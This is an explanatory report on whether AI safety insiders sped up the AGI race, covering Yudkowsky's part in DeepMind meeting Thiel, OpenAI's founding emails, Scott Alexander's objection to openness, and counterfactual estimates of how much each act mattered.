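# Did the AI safety community start the AGI race? Insiders' regrets and defences

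## Who makes the charge, and what it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers, has warned since about 2000 that AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic lead the attempt to build it, and members of the community were involved in the early history of all three. Some of them now think that their introductions, warnings, money and research brought dangerous AI closer. Others answer that the race would have happened anyway, or that the world is better off if some of the people in the race worry about the risks.

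On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is the writer and researcher who has argued longest and most prominently that AGI will probably kill everyone. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), a newsletter item from the same month, preserves the text of the post. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI", helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and playing a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI.

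Altman's statement is first-hand evidence about why OpenAI was founded, since he co-founded it, but he had no part in founding DeepMind. However, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes talks between Altman and the investor Peter Thiel about DeepMind's progress, and reports that Yudkowsky helped to connect the company with Thiel. Altman marked "more than anyone else" as his opinion. He and Yudkowsky were not close, and in December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If Yudkowsky influenced Altman, he probably did it through his writing and through other people.

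Altman went on to joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian hostile to the safety community, agreed with Altman in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), but wrote that he was partly trolling. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) presents the joke as Altman's actual view, introducing Yudkowsky as someone who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel.

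### The community and the labs

Yudkowsky founded the community's oldest organisation in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They called it the Singularity Institute, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its declared purpose at the start, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". (The founders meant to build the thing, in other words. They changed the mission in 2007.)

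A circle of people who call themselves rationalists formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, the website he started in 2009. They try to reason better than people usually do, and many of them came to see AI as the greatest danger of the century. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, arose at about the same time and shares many members with the rationalists. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, came out of effective altruism. It made AI safety a focus in 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

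The labs, as people in the field call the companies that build the most advanced models, came in this order:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

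Altman announced ChatGPT as "an early demo" in a thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Timelines Wiki treats ChatGPT's release as the likely trigger of the 2023 "arms race" among Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the public's eyes, the race was about two months old when Altman wrote the post about Yudkowsky, though it was more than twelve years old if dated from DeepMind's founding.

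### Four claims in one accusation

The charge "You helped to start the AGI race" contains at least four claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The *cause* claim is that an act helped a lab form or advance. The *size* claim is that the act sped up the arrival of powerful AI by enough to matter. The *value* claim is that the act was bad on balance, or "net negative" as the community puts it, after counting both its good and bad effects. The *responsibility* claim is that the people who did it should have known better at the time.

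Someone can accept one of these claims and consistently reject the others, as an invented case shows. In 2012 a philanthropist, Anna, pays a year's rent for a small AI company that is about to close. The company survives and grows, and Anna accepts that her money made this possible. But five larger companies were pursuing the same results, so she thinks she brought AGI forward by a few weeks at most. She thinks this was worth it, because her company tests its models for dangerous behaviour and its rivals have copied the tests. If the tests prove useless and the company reckless, she will still say that nobody could have foreseen it in 2012. Anna admits that her money had an effect, but denies that the effect was large, that it was bad on balance, and that she would be to blame if it was.

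Other combinations are just as coherent. In his post, Altman claims a causal effect of enormous size and, if his joke about the prize is at all serious, treats the result as good. Someone could also hold that an act made no difference to *when* AGI arrives but a large difference to *who* builds it. Its size, as defined here, would then be zero, but its value could still be great. Many defences of the labs take this form: without DeepMind and OpenAI, the leaders would have been finance firms or technology giants that never considered extinction.

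The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Letters, accounts and the memories of those present can settle whether the community helped cause the race. Estimating how large its effect was requires a guess about what would have happened without it. Judging whether that effect was good or bad depends on all of this plus a view of how dangerous AI is, which people in the field disagree about most. Judging responsibility calls for dated documents that show what people knew, or had heard from critics, before they acted.

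### What would have happened anyway

Most disputes about size are disputes about counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act.

Suppose a start-up needs $2 million, and a donor supplies it in January 2012. Without the donor, an ordinary investor would have supplied it in January 2013. A historian could truthfully write that the donor got the company going, but the donor's counterfactual effect was to get it going a year earlier.

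The effect on the whole field can be smaller still. Suppose the start-up makes an important discovery in January 2016, and with the later start would have made it in January 2017. If a rival was on course to make the same discovery in July 2016, the donor brought it forward by six months rather than a year.

In real cases nobody knows that the investor would have turned up. Leave the rival out, and say there was an 80 per cent chance of the investor appearing a year later and a 20 per cent chance that the company would have died, leaving the discovery to wait six years for somebody else. The expected effect of the donation is then

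0.8 × 1 year + 0.2 × 6 years = 2 years.

More than half of that comes from the unlikely branch. So a donor who says "someone else would probably have funded it" can be right about the probability and still have had a substantial expected effect. (The numbers are made up, and for the actual labs there is no agreed way to fill them in.)

The accusation concerns a community as well as individuals, which further complicates it. Suppose two donors in the same circle of friends are each willing to fund a company, and nobody outside the circle is. If one of them funds it, that donor's counterfactual effect is zero, because the friend would have paid instead. The friend, who did nothing, had no effect either. Yet without the circle, the company would not exist. "Somebody else would have done it" may be a decent defence for one donor, but it is a poor defence for the group if that somebody else belonged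 to it.

If the safety community hardly changed how AI developed, it deserves less blame for the race but also less credit for any good it did. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement, and that companies would have done much of the safety work for their own reasons, because customers do not want a black box. The commenter concludes that effective altruists might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and chicken welfare.

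### Outside critics

Torres makes the most sweeping version of the charge, that no group has done more to speed up the race than the "doomers", who expect AGI to end in extinction. By Torres's account, they founded some of the companies, gave others early money, popularised the idea of AGI and went to work in the labs. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in early 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Torres thinks many of these people expected somebody to build AGI eventually and decided it had better be them. They now want governments to listen to them, which Torres compares to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be captain.

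The names and dates in Torres's essay make a respectable case that the people it names helped cause the race, but Torres offers very little evidence of how much they contributed. Torres suggests that without them there would probably be no race today, but never estimates what Google or Facebook would have done by themselves. Torres's advice that governments stop listening to rationalists and effective altruists doesn't follow from the history either, because people who are to blame for a danger can still be right about it.

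Other critics object to the community's beliefs or its current ties to AI companies. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the wish to build AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism; Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises their work. In November 2026, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies, and called on "humanists" to take the lead instead.

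This charge is often confused with a different one, that AI companies invented the talk of extinction to sell products or win favourable regulation. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers that the heads of the labs voiced the same fears before they had labs. His best evidence is a 62-page record of a debate about strategy in October 2013 between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. This is a strong reply to the cynics. It also supports the first half of the charge against the safety community, that the worry came before the companies, but it does not show that the worry caused the companies to be founded.

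### Who counts as an insider

This report is mainly about what insiders say. An insider is someone who did research, gave money, wrote or organised within the AI safety community before or during the events in question, including people who later founded or joined labs. Amodei is the clearest case. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that the company's safety team so far consisted of himself and the researcher Paul Christiano, and that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. Four years later he co-founded a competitor, so he is both a member of the community and one of the people whose conduct is in dispute. Altman is a borderline case. He says Yudkowsky influenced him, and Torres cites press profiles that tie him to the rationalists and effective altruists, but he speaks mainly as the head of a lab that gained from the events he describes.

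The physicist Max Tegmark has described the AI safety community as splitting into two camps, one that wants to race to superintelligence "safely" and one that rejects the race. An effective altruist shared his essay on the movement's forum under the title *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. The poster concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism belonged to the racing camp, and had largely stopped identifying with the movement because of it.

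The bluntest recent charge from inside comes from Richard Ngo. He worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and designed a widely used introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, as AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022) records. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) Ngo argues that alignment researchers, whose job is to make AI systems pursue what people intend, played a major role in advancing capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. In his view they helped the three leading companies to push towards AGI under the banner of safety, and this was "not a subtle effect". That is a claim about cause and size together. (Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, puts the charge more broadly still.)

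Ngo partly includes himself in the charge. He has written that Open Philanthropy and other groups, "including my past self", pushed hard for the community to adopt the concepts of mainstream machine learning, and he considers this a significant mistake. But he admits only to promoting a way of thinking, and the charge that research sped up the labs falls largely on other people.

The replies to Ngo are mostly about responsibility. A commenter on his earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, grants that all this was perhaps bound to happen, but adds that nobody has to jump onto a slippery slope with enthusiasm. On that view, a person can be at fault even if the outcome would have been the same without them. A longer response, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), asks instead what else the community could have done. It reviews OpenAI's internal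 struggles, from Musk's departure to the fight over turning the company fully into a for-profit business, and finds that the safety side won only two of them. It allows that trusting Anthropic too much might be a mistake "if we had a different plan", but cannot find one.

This is a fair objection to blaming people for failing to stop the labs. It is weaker against the complaint that they gave a lab money, staff or a research method, because declining to help takes far less power than stopping someone else.

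Insiders' testimony needs some care even when it is a confession. An admission usually deserves more trust than an accusation because it goes against the speaker's interest. But "I helped to start the most important race in history" also makes the speaker sound important, and a regretful person may be right about what they did but overrate how much it mattered.

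## DeepMind: introducing its founders to Peter Thiel

The AI safety community's earliest alleged contribution to the AGI race was introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who needed money to build AGI, met Thiel, and he became DeepMind's first major investor. Most accounts credit Yudkowsky with introducing them, and in his 2023 post Altman counted this among Yudkowsky's contributions to AGI.

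### How the founders reached Thiel

Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute since 2005. The New Statesman (2025) and a LessWrong post, *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, both describe him as an early funder. The post lists other ties too: Thiel spoke at the first effective altruism summit in 2013, and for many years he funded Leverage Research, a group close to the rationalist scene. It also counts him among the main proponents of the "Great Stagnation" hypothesis, which holds that technological progress has slowed down badly. Someone who believes that might be glad to pay both for people who worry about AGI and for people who want to build it. (In 2010 they were often the same people.)

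Thiel also funded the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, named after the hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. The institute sold the name to Ray Kurzweil's Singularity University in 2012, according to an email that Zack Davis, a member of the community since 2008, wrote to a journalist and later published.

Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, credits Legg with popularising the term "artificial general intelligence" and describes him as Hassabis's link to people like Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis, so his book comes closest to DeepMind's own account. According to the review, Mallaby writes that the two men went to America to find seed capital, that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky introduced them both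 to Thiel.

So Legg got at least a valuable contact through Yudkowsky. It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky also shaped his views. People in the community remember Legg writing sensibly about the dangers of AI, on his blog and in an interview, when it was much harder to say such things in public. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's influence, but Legg could have reached the same views by himself.

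Kevin Roose's September 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky (also published by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*) gives a shorter version of the same story, in which Yudkowsky made the introduction in 2010. Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), agrees. In the version on LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at a conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and secured his backing. That version does not mention an introduction. Alton's Spectator article, *The end is nigh*, is the most careful, saying only that Yudkowsky "played a role".

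The versions are easy to reconcile, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction at the conference or around it, but they differ about how much he personally did. In the LittleSis version he contributed an event, and in Mallaby's he also made a personal introduction. DeepMind's founders had crossed the Atlantic looking for money and had picked a conference with a rich backer, so they might well have reached Thiel without him.

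The introduction alone didn't secure the investment. In a podcast interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby said that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed it when most people saw AI as a dead end. StationLM's *The Last Invention* puts the sum at $2.5 million, but that figure comes from a podcast summary and is best treated as approximate.

### What Yudkowsky has said

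Yudkowsky has said much less about this episode than other people have said on his behalf. Roose interviewed him several times for the profile, but the version DT Next printed quotes no regret from him about the introduction. It does quote him on the AI companies in general, "every last one of which should be shut down". He rated OpenAI's management as worse than the others and some of Anthropic's employees as better, which leaves DeepMind somewhere in the middle. He presumably takes no pride in having helped to start a company he wants closed, but Roose's article leaves unclear whether he regrets the introduction or thinks it changed very little.

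One community member has written that Yudkowsky, "by his own admission", mainly got a lot of people interested in AI, helped DeepMind and OpenAI come into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. Another vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but could come up with only a tweet saying roughly that everyone had been getting along until Elon Musk blew it all up. If that memory is accurate, it suggests a different regret. The tweet is presumably about the founding of OpenAI, which would place DeepMind in the better period before it.

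Yudkowsky's most informative remarks on DeepMind come from an online argument with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. Taylor recalled that at a retreat she had proposed convincing people at DeepMind to care about alignment. By her account, MIRI's leaders called this naive and thought it better to compete. Yudkowsky didn't remember saying so, and said it didn't sound like him. He wrote that he generally credited Hassabis with being "more clueful than many", though unfortunately not quite on the same page as him. He was "even more positive" about Legg, but did not have the impression that Legg was in charge.

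That is qualified praise, and he wrote it years after Google had bought the company. He probably wouldn't have put it that way if he had thought the introduction was a catastrophe. But he was judging the two men, which is little evidence of whether he thought their company should exist. In the same exchange, he suggested that he might actually have said at the retreat that it was unclear whether Hassabis could stop Google's chief executive from "turning up the dial on an AGI", even if Hassabis thought it a bad idea.

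Taylor had described a plan to develop precursors of AGI inside MIRI to compete with DeepMind and others. Yudkowsky answered that he had never been shy about saying he would do this if he could, though it looked less hopeful in 2020 than in 2010. So at the time of the introduction he wanted careful people to build AGI, and did not yet hold his present view that nobody should. He had met two founders who took the danger more seriously than almost anyone else in the field.

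Michael Vassar, who ran the Singularity Institute for a time after 2008, remembers the group's aims differently. In a conversation Davis recorded in October 2025, Vassar pointed to a copy of Yudkowsky's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said this had been everybody's goal all along. Yudkowsky is the better witness to what he himself wanted in 2010, and his answer agrees with the institute's founding purpose.

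His state of mind in 2010 helps explain the introduction but doesn't fully excuse it. He had already argued for years that a powerful AI would not be friendly by default and that making it friendly would be very hard. That argument applied to DeepMind as much as to anyone else. He didn't need an outside critic to point this out, and none of the accounts of the meeting mentions one.

### Other money in 2010, and Google's money

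In 2010, few investors wanted to fund what most people saw as a dead end. According to another review of Mallaby's book, LessWrong's *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had given up on investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream.

The first half of this suggests a large counterfactual effect. If Thiel invested partly because other investors would not, DeepMind could not easily have replaced him that year. The second half suggests a smaller one. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, showed what neural networks could do when they ran on graphics chips, and a scramble for AI researchers followed. Thiel had nothing to do with that. Had DeepMind failed to raise money in 2010, its founders could have tried again two or three years later in a much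 friendlier market, if they had not given up by then.

It is worth keeping Yudkowsky's share apart from the community's. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Hassabis and Legg, once at the Summit, had a 70 per cent chance of meeting Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. Suppose also that if they had missed him, there was a 60 per cent chance that nobody else would have funded them before the market changed. The chance that Yudkowsky's introduction decided the matter is then

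0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18,

or about one in five. Now take away the Summit as well, and the circle through which Legg knew about it. The founders would almost certainly have missed Thiel, and the figure for the community as a whole rises to nearly 60 per cent. One can think that Yudkowsky's introduction probably made no difference and still think that the community he had gathered probably did.

Later investors do little to weaken this point. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, came from the same community. He says in a correction in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined after the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent.

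Thiel paid for the institute and the conference, but he probably never feared AI as much as Yudkowsky did, and he certainly doesn't now. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings reported by Gizmodo, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

Thiel's money did not last long. Salaries in the field were rising quickly, and DeepMind had to keep hiring. According to *Book Review* on Millicosm, Thiel could not or would not supply the capital, and Hassabis was spending half his time looking for investors in California and hating it. He decided to sell. Musk, who had a small stake, bragged about the company to Google co-founder Larry Page. A bidding war followed that only Google could win, and it bought DeepMind in 2014.

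Most of what made DeepMind famous came after Google bought it. Its program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used the transformer, a type of neural network that other researchers at Google invented. Gemini, Google's family of language models, appeared after Google merged DeepMind with its older research group, Google Brain. Google had chips, data and many researchers of its own, so it would still have been one of the strongest AI companies in the world without DeepMind.

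The early money did pay for one important result. In December 2013, a few weeks before Google bought the company, DeepMind showed a machine that had learned to play Atari games, which presumably helped make the company worth competing for. The argument for a large effect therefore has to be that Thiel's investment kept DeepMind running long enough for Google to buy it, and that Google then spent far more on AGI than it would have otherwise. The last step is plausible, but nobody has shown how much more Google spent as a result.

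DeepMind was also slow to adopt the approach behind the race of the 2020s. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence, according to LessWrong's *Book review*, and around 2019 they underestimated how much models would improve simply by getting larger. DeepMind may have contributed most to the race indirectly, by alarming the people who then started OpenAI.

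### Safety at DeepMind, and the terms of the sale

People who defend the introduction mostly point to who leads the field. One member of the community, replying to the supposed confession, thought Yudkowsky was "completely wrong" to see his influence as harmful. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary orgs" like Google, Microsoft or Facebook. They considered it a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI led instead, and credited Yudkowsky with bringing that about.

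*Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview, describes safety as a founding condition of DeepMind. Very few technology companies in 2010 had considered the risk of human extinction. But the founders' approach left much of the safety work for later. Just before DeepMind began, Legg sketched his preferred plan in an online comment. A parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. That would be much too late if alignment takes decades, as Yudkowsky came to think.

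A more obvious weakness in the defence is that Google is on the list of mercenary organisations. DeepMind was independent for about four years before Google bought it. After that, whether the world was better off with DeepMind in the lead depended largely on the terms Hassabis had got from Google.

According to *Book Review* on Millicosm, Hassabis wanted an oversight committee to make sure AI was deployed ethically and safely. A later critic of Google's military work says he sold on condition that the technology would not go to uses such as autonomous weapons. *Book Review* on the AI Book Review newsletter notes that *The Infinity Machine* also records a promise of some independence from Google and a headquarters in London. Hassabis did not fully trust a large corporation with what might become the most powerful technology in history. He invited Musk to join the committee, partly to avoid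 hard feelings over the sale, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, hosted a tense meeting.

That was in 2015, and the committee achieved nothing afterwards. By the end of the year Musk had co-founded a rival lab. *Book Review* on Millicosm calls the oversight plan a complete failure and says Google has since fully absorbed DeepMind.

The ban on weapons lasted longer. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and surveillance, and Hassabis and DeepMind signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped the exclusions in 2025, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

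Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent that contract and resigned over it. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight it. As a last attempt, Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send his proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis helped write the post removing the ban.

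A company could handle military contracts badly and still approach AGI carefully. But in this episode, the promises made at the sale couldn't bind Google once they became inconvenient, which bears directly on the worry about the dial that Yudkowsky raised in his argument with Taylor.

Hassabis has said he came to think that the energy going into negotiations with Google would be better spent on "creating real trust", and that safety "isn't about governance structures". He has kept speaking about the danger, and in 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if things became serious enough. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of Yudkowsky's book, was glad that Hassabis called this a pivotal moment in history, but disappointed that he offered no plan for what to do once a model turned out to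 be dangerous.

Trust of this kind depends on who holds the job. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of departures. According to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026), he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab.

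## OpenAI: how warnings about AI helped to found a second lab

Elon Musk and Sam Altman were still worried about AI after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By the end of 2015 they had founded OpenAI, largely because they feared what would happen if Google built AGI first. That fear came partly from the AI safety community, but the new lab dismayed two of the community's best-known writers.

### From a book to a business plan

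In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might pass very quickly from below human ability to far above it, that nobody knew how to align such a system's goals with people's, and that the first one could therefore determine humanity's future. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for years to a smaller audience. Musk and Altman both read the book, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

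Saying that Bostrom gave them the idea would overstate his influence. Musk testified in 2026 that he had worried about AI "for a very long time". According to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*, he said he turned to AI in earnest after meetings with Barack Obama and Google failed to address the risks.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico to bring AI researchers together with people who feared AI. Musk attended and soon afterwards gave the institute $10 million for safety research, so his first response to the warnings was roughly what the people giving them wanted.

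Altman learned of DeepMind's progress in talks with Peter Thiel, a part-time partner at Y Combinator. Altman ran the firm, which funds and trains start-ups.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

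Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises a fuller plan that Altman sent a month later. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed five people to govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. He also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, and advised releasing it after the lab had got going. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

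Over the autumn they discussed safeguards. Altman wanted a safety board to hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous, and proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the lab released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk wanted to call the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief".

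When Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an announcement that mentioned $100 million, Musk said the lab would sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He wanted the announcement to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. He eventually gave at least $38 million, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

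### Musk's version in court

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation, that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Page co-founded Google and was then a close friend. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk's testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an open-source non-profit.

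Accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, puts it in 2013. Musk testified that it happened in 2015, and the New York Times has placed it at his birthday party that summer. By his birthday, 28 June, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. The quarrel may well have strengthened his resolve, but it cannot be the whole explanation for a lab that Altman had proposed in May 2015.

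Musk also had a reason to stress the founding ideals, because he was suing OpenAI for betraying them. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal.

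The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they fell out. But Altman was trying to win over Musk, a billionaire whose fears he knew, so his emails may be a better guide to Musk's motives than to his own. Altman's colleagues were also unsure what motivated him. In September 2017, during a fight over who would control the company, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

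Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Yascha Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman were "all about safety", and that OpenAI's founding was "like a competitive safety thing" directed at DeepMind. His description is fair if "safety" includes who is in charge. In their 2015 emails, the founders wrote much more about who would build AGI than about how to control it.

### Scott Alexander's objection

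OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was safer than having a few, and that OpenAI would share whatever it developed. Levy asked whether sharing it would help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs could contain the occasional bad actor much better than anyone could contain a single, vastly more powerful AI.

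Six days after the launch, Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that both sides of the interview were worrying about the wrong danger. They took for granted that somebody would be able to *use* a superintelligence. In Bostrom's view, being able to use one at all would already be a triumph.

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and kill everyone, and will test his design for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't want to hurt anybody, but he ignores the danger and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so openness lets the most careless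 person in the world decide how soon that happens.

Alexander made clear that the argument depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the level of a cow to far beyond humans in weeks or months. The second is a control problem, meaning that a powerful AI may pursue something its makers never intended and resist correction. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many AIs of similar strength and OpenAI's approach makes sense. But if both conditions hold, giving everyone their own AI is pointless, because soon nobody will control the AIs.

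He then considered the dangers that openness was supposed to prevent, and thought none of them was nearly as bad as extinction. Microsoft once dominated computing, but competitors overtook it, and governments break up companies that grow too strong. Even a world run by Google would, in his view, be a much smaller disaster than human extinction.

The founders read the essay. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court file sent it to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever replied to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, to help recruitment, and Musk answered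 his message with "Yup".

So within a month of the launch the founders privately accepted a good part of the objection. They did not hide this completely, since in March Brockman prepared an answer for Wired magazine saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But they conceded the point only for the last stage, and a careless builder also gains from the years of published research before it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had since left for Tesla, made a related point to Musk in early 2018. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and went on publishing, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" by handing Google advances that were easy to copy.

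AI has since advanced over years rather than weeks, so Alexander's most dramatic scenario has not happened. But a version of the objection doesn't depend on that scenario, only on a close race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good, but warned that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI. This would make it more likely that a lab could not take precautions and still win. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) reprints the passage.

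The community did not unite behind the critics. Krakovna (2016) recorded the following summer, in *Clopen AI*, that people in the community disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear that only a few people would have the power to create AGI and choose its values.

### Yudkowsky and the "spirit of cooperation"

Yudkowsky's complaint is broader than Alexander's. He wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch. In his view, nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, and the net effect of their lives was their share in this harm "plus a rounding error".

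In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky recalled that Musk had come to a conference about the looming risk of an AI disaster. (He doesn't name the conference, but the description fits Puerto Rico.) Yudkowsky had thought this might be the moment when powerful people noticed the danger and humanity began to act as if it cared. Instead, he said, the conference led to OpenAI, "nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky described Musk's remedy as putting a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky remembered concluding, "So this is what humanity will elect to do", and crying late at night.

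Musk and DeepMind had cooperated to some extent before OpenAI existed. He became DeepMind's competitor within months of hosting its oversight committee, and the tone changed at once. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and seemed ready to "go to war". The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress", that the staff needed a high sense of urgency, and that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped". That December he wondered whether making OpenAI a non-profit had been a mistake, because the sense of urgency was too low. A team in that mood seems unlikely to have stopped for a year to test something.

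Commenters in the community asked what the cooperation had consisted of, and one doubted that its prospects had been good even without OpenAI. The founding emails partly support this doubt. By May 2015 Altman had decided that he did not want Google to build AGI first, and in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". Companies were also competing for researchers before OpenAI had done anything. Brockman's notes on pay from early 2016 mention one engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and a founding member who had turned down Facebook's verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. Even a critic who thought OpenAI's launch was harmful accepted that more labs would plausibly have appeared before the decisive period.

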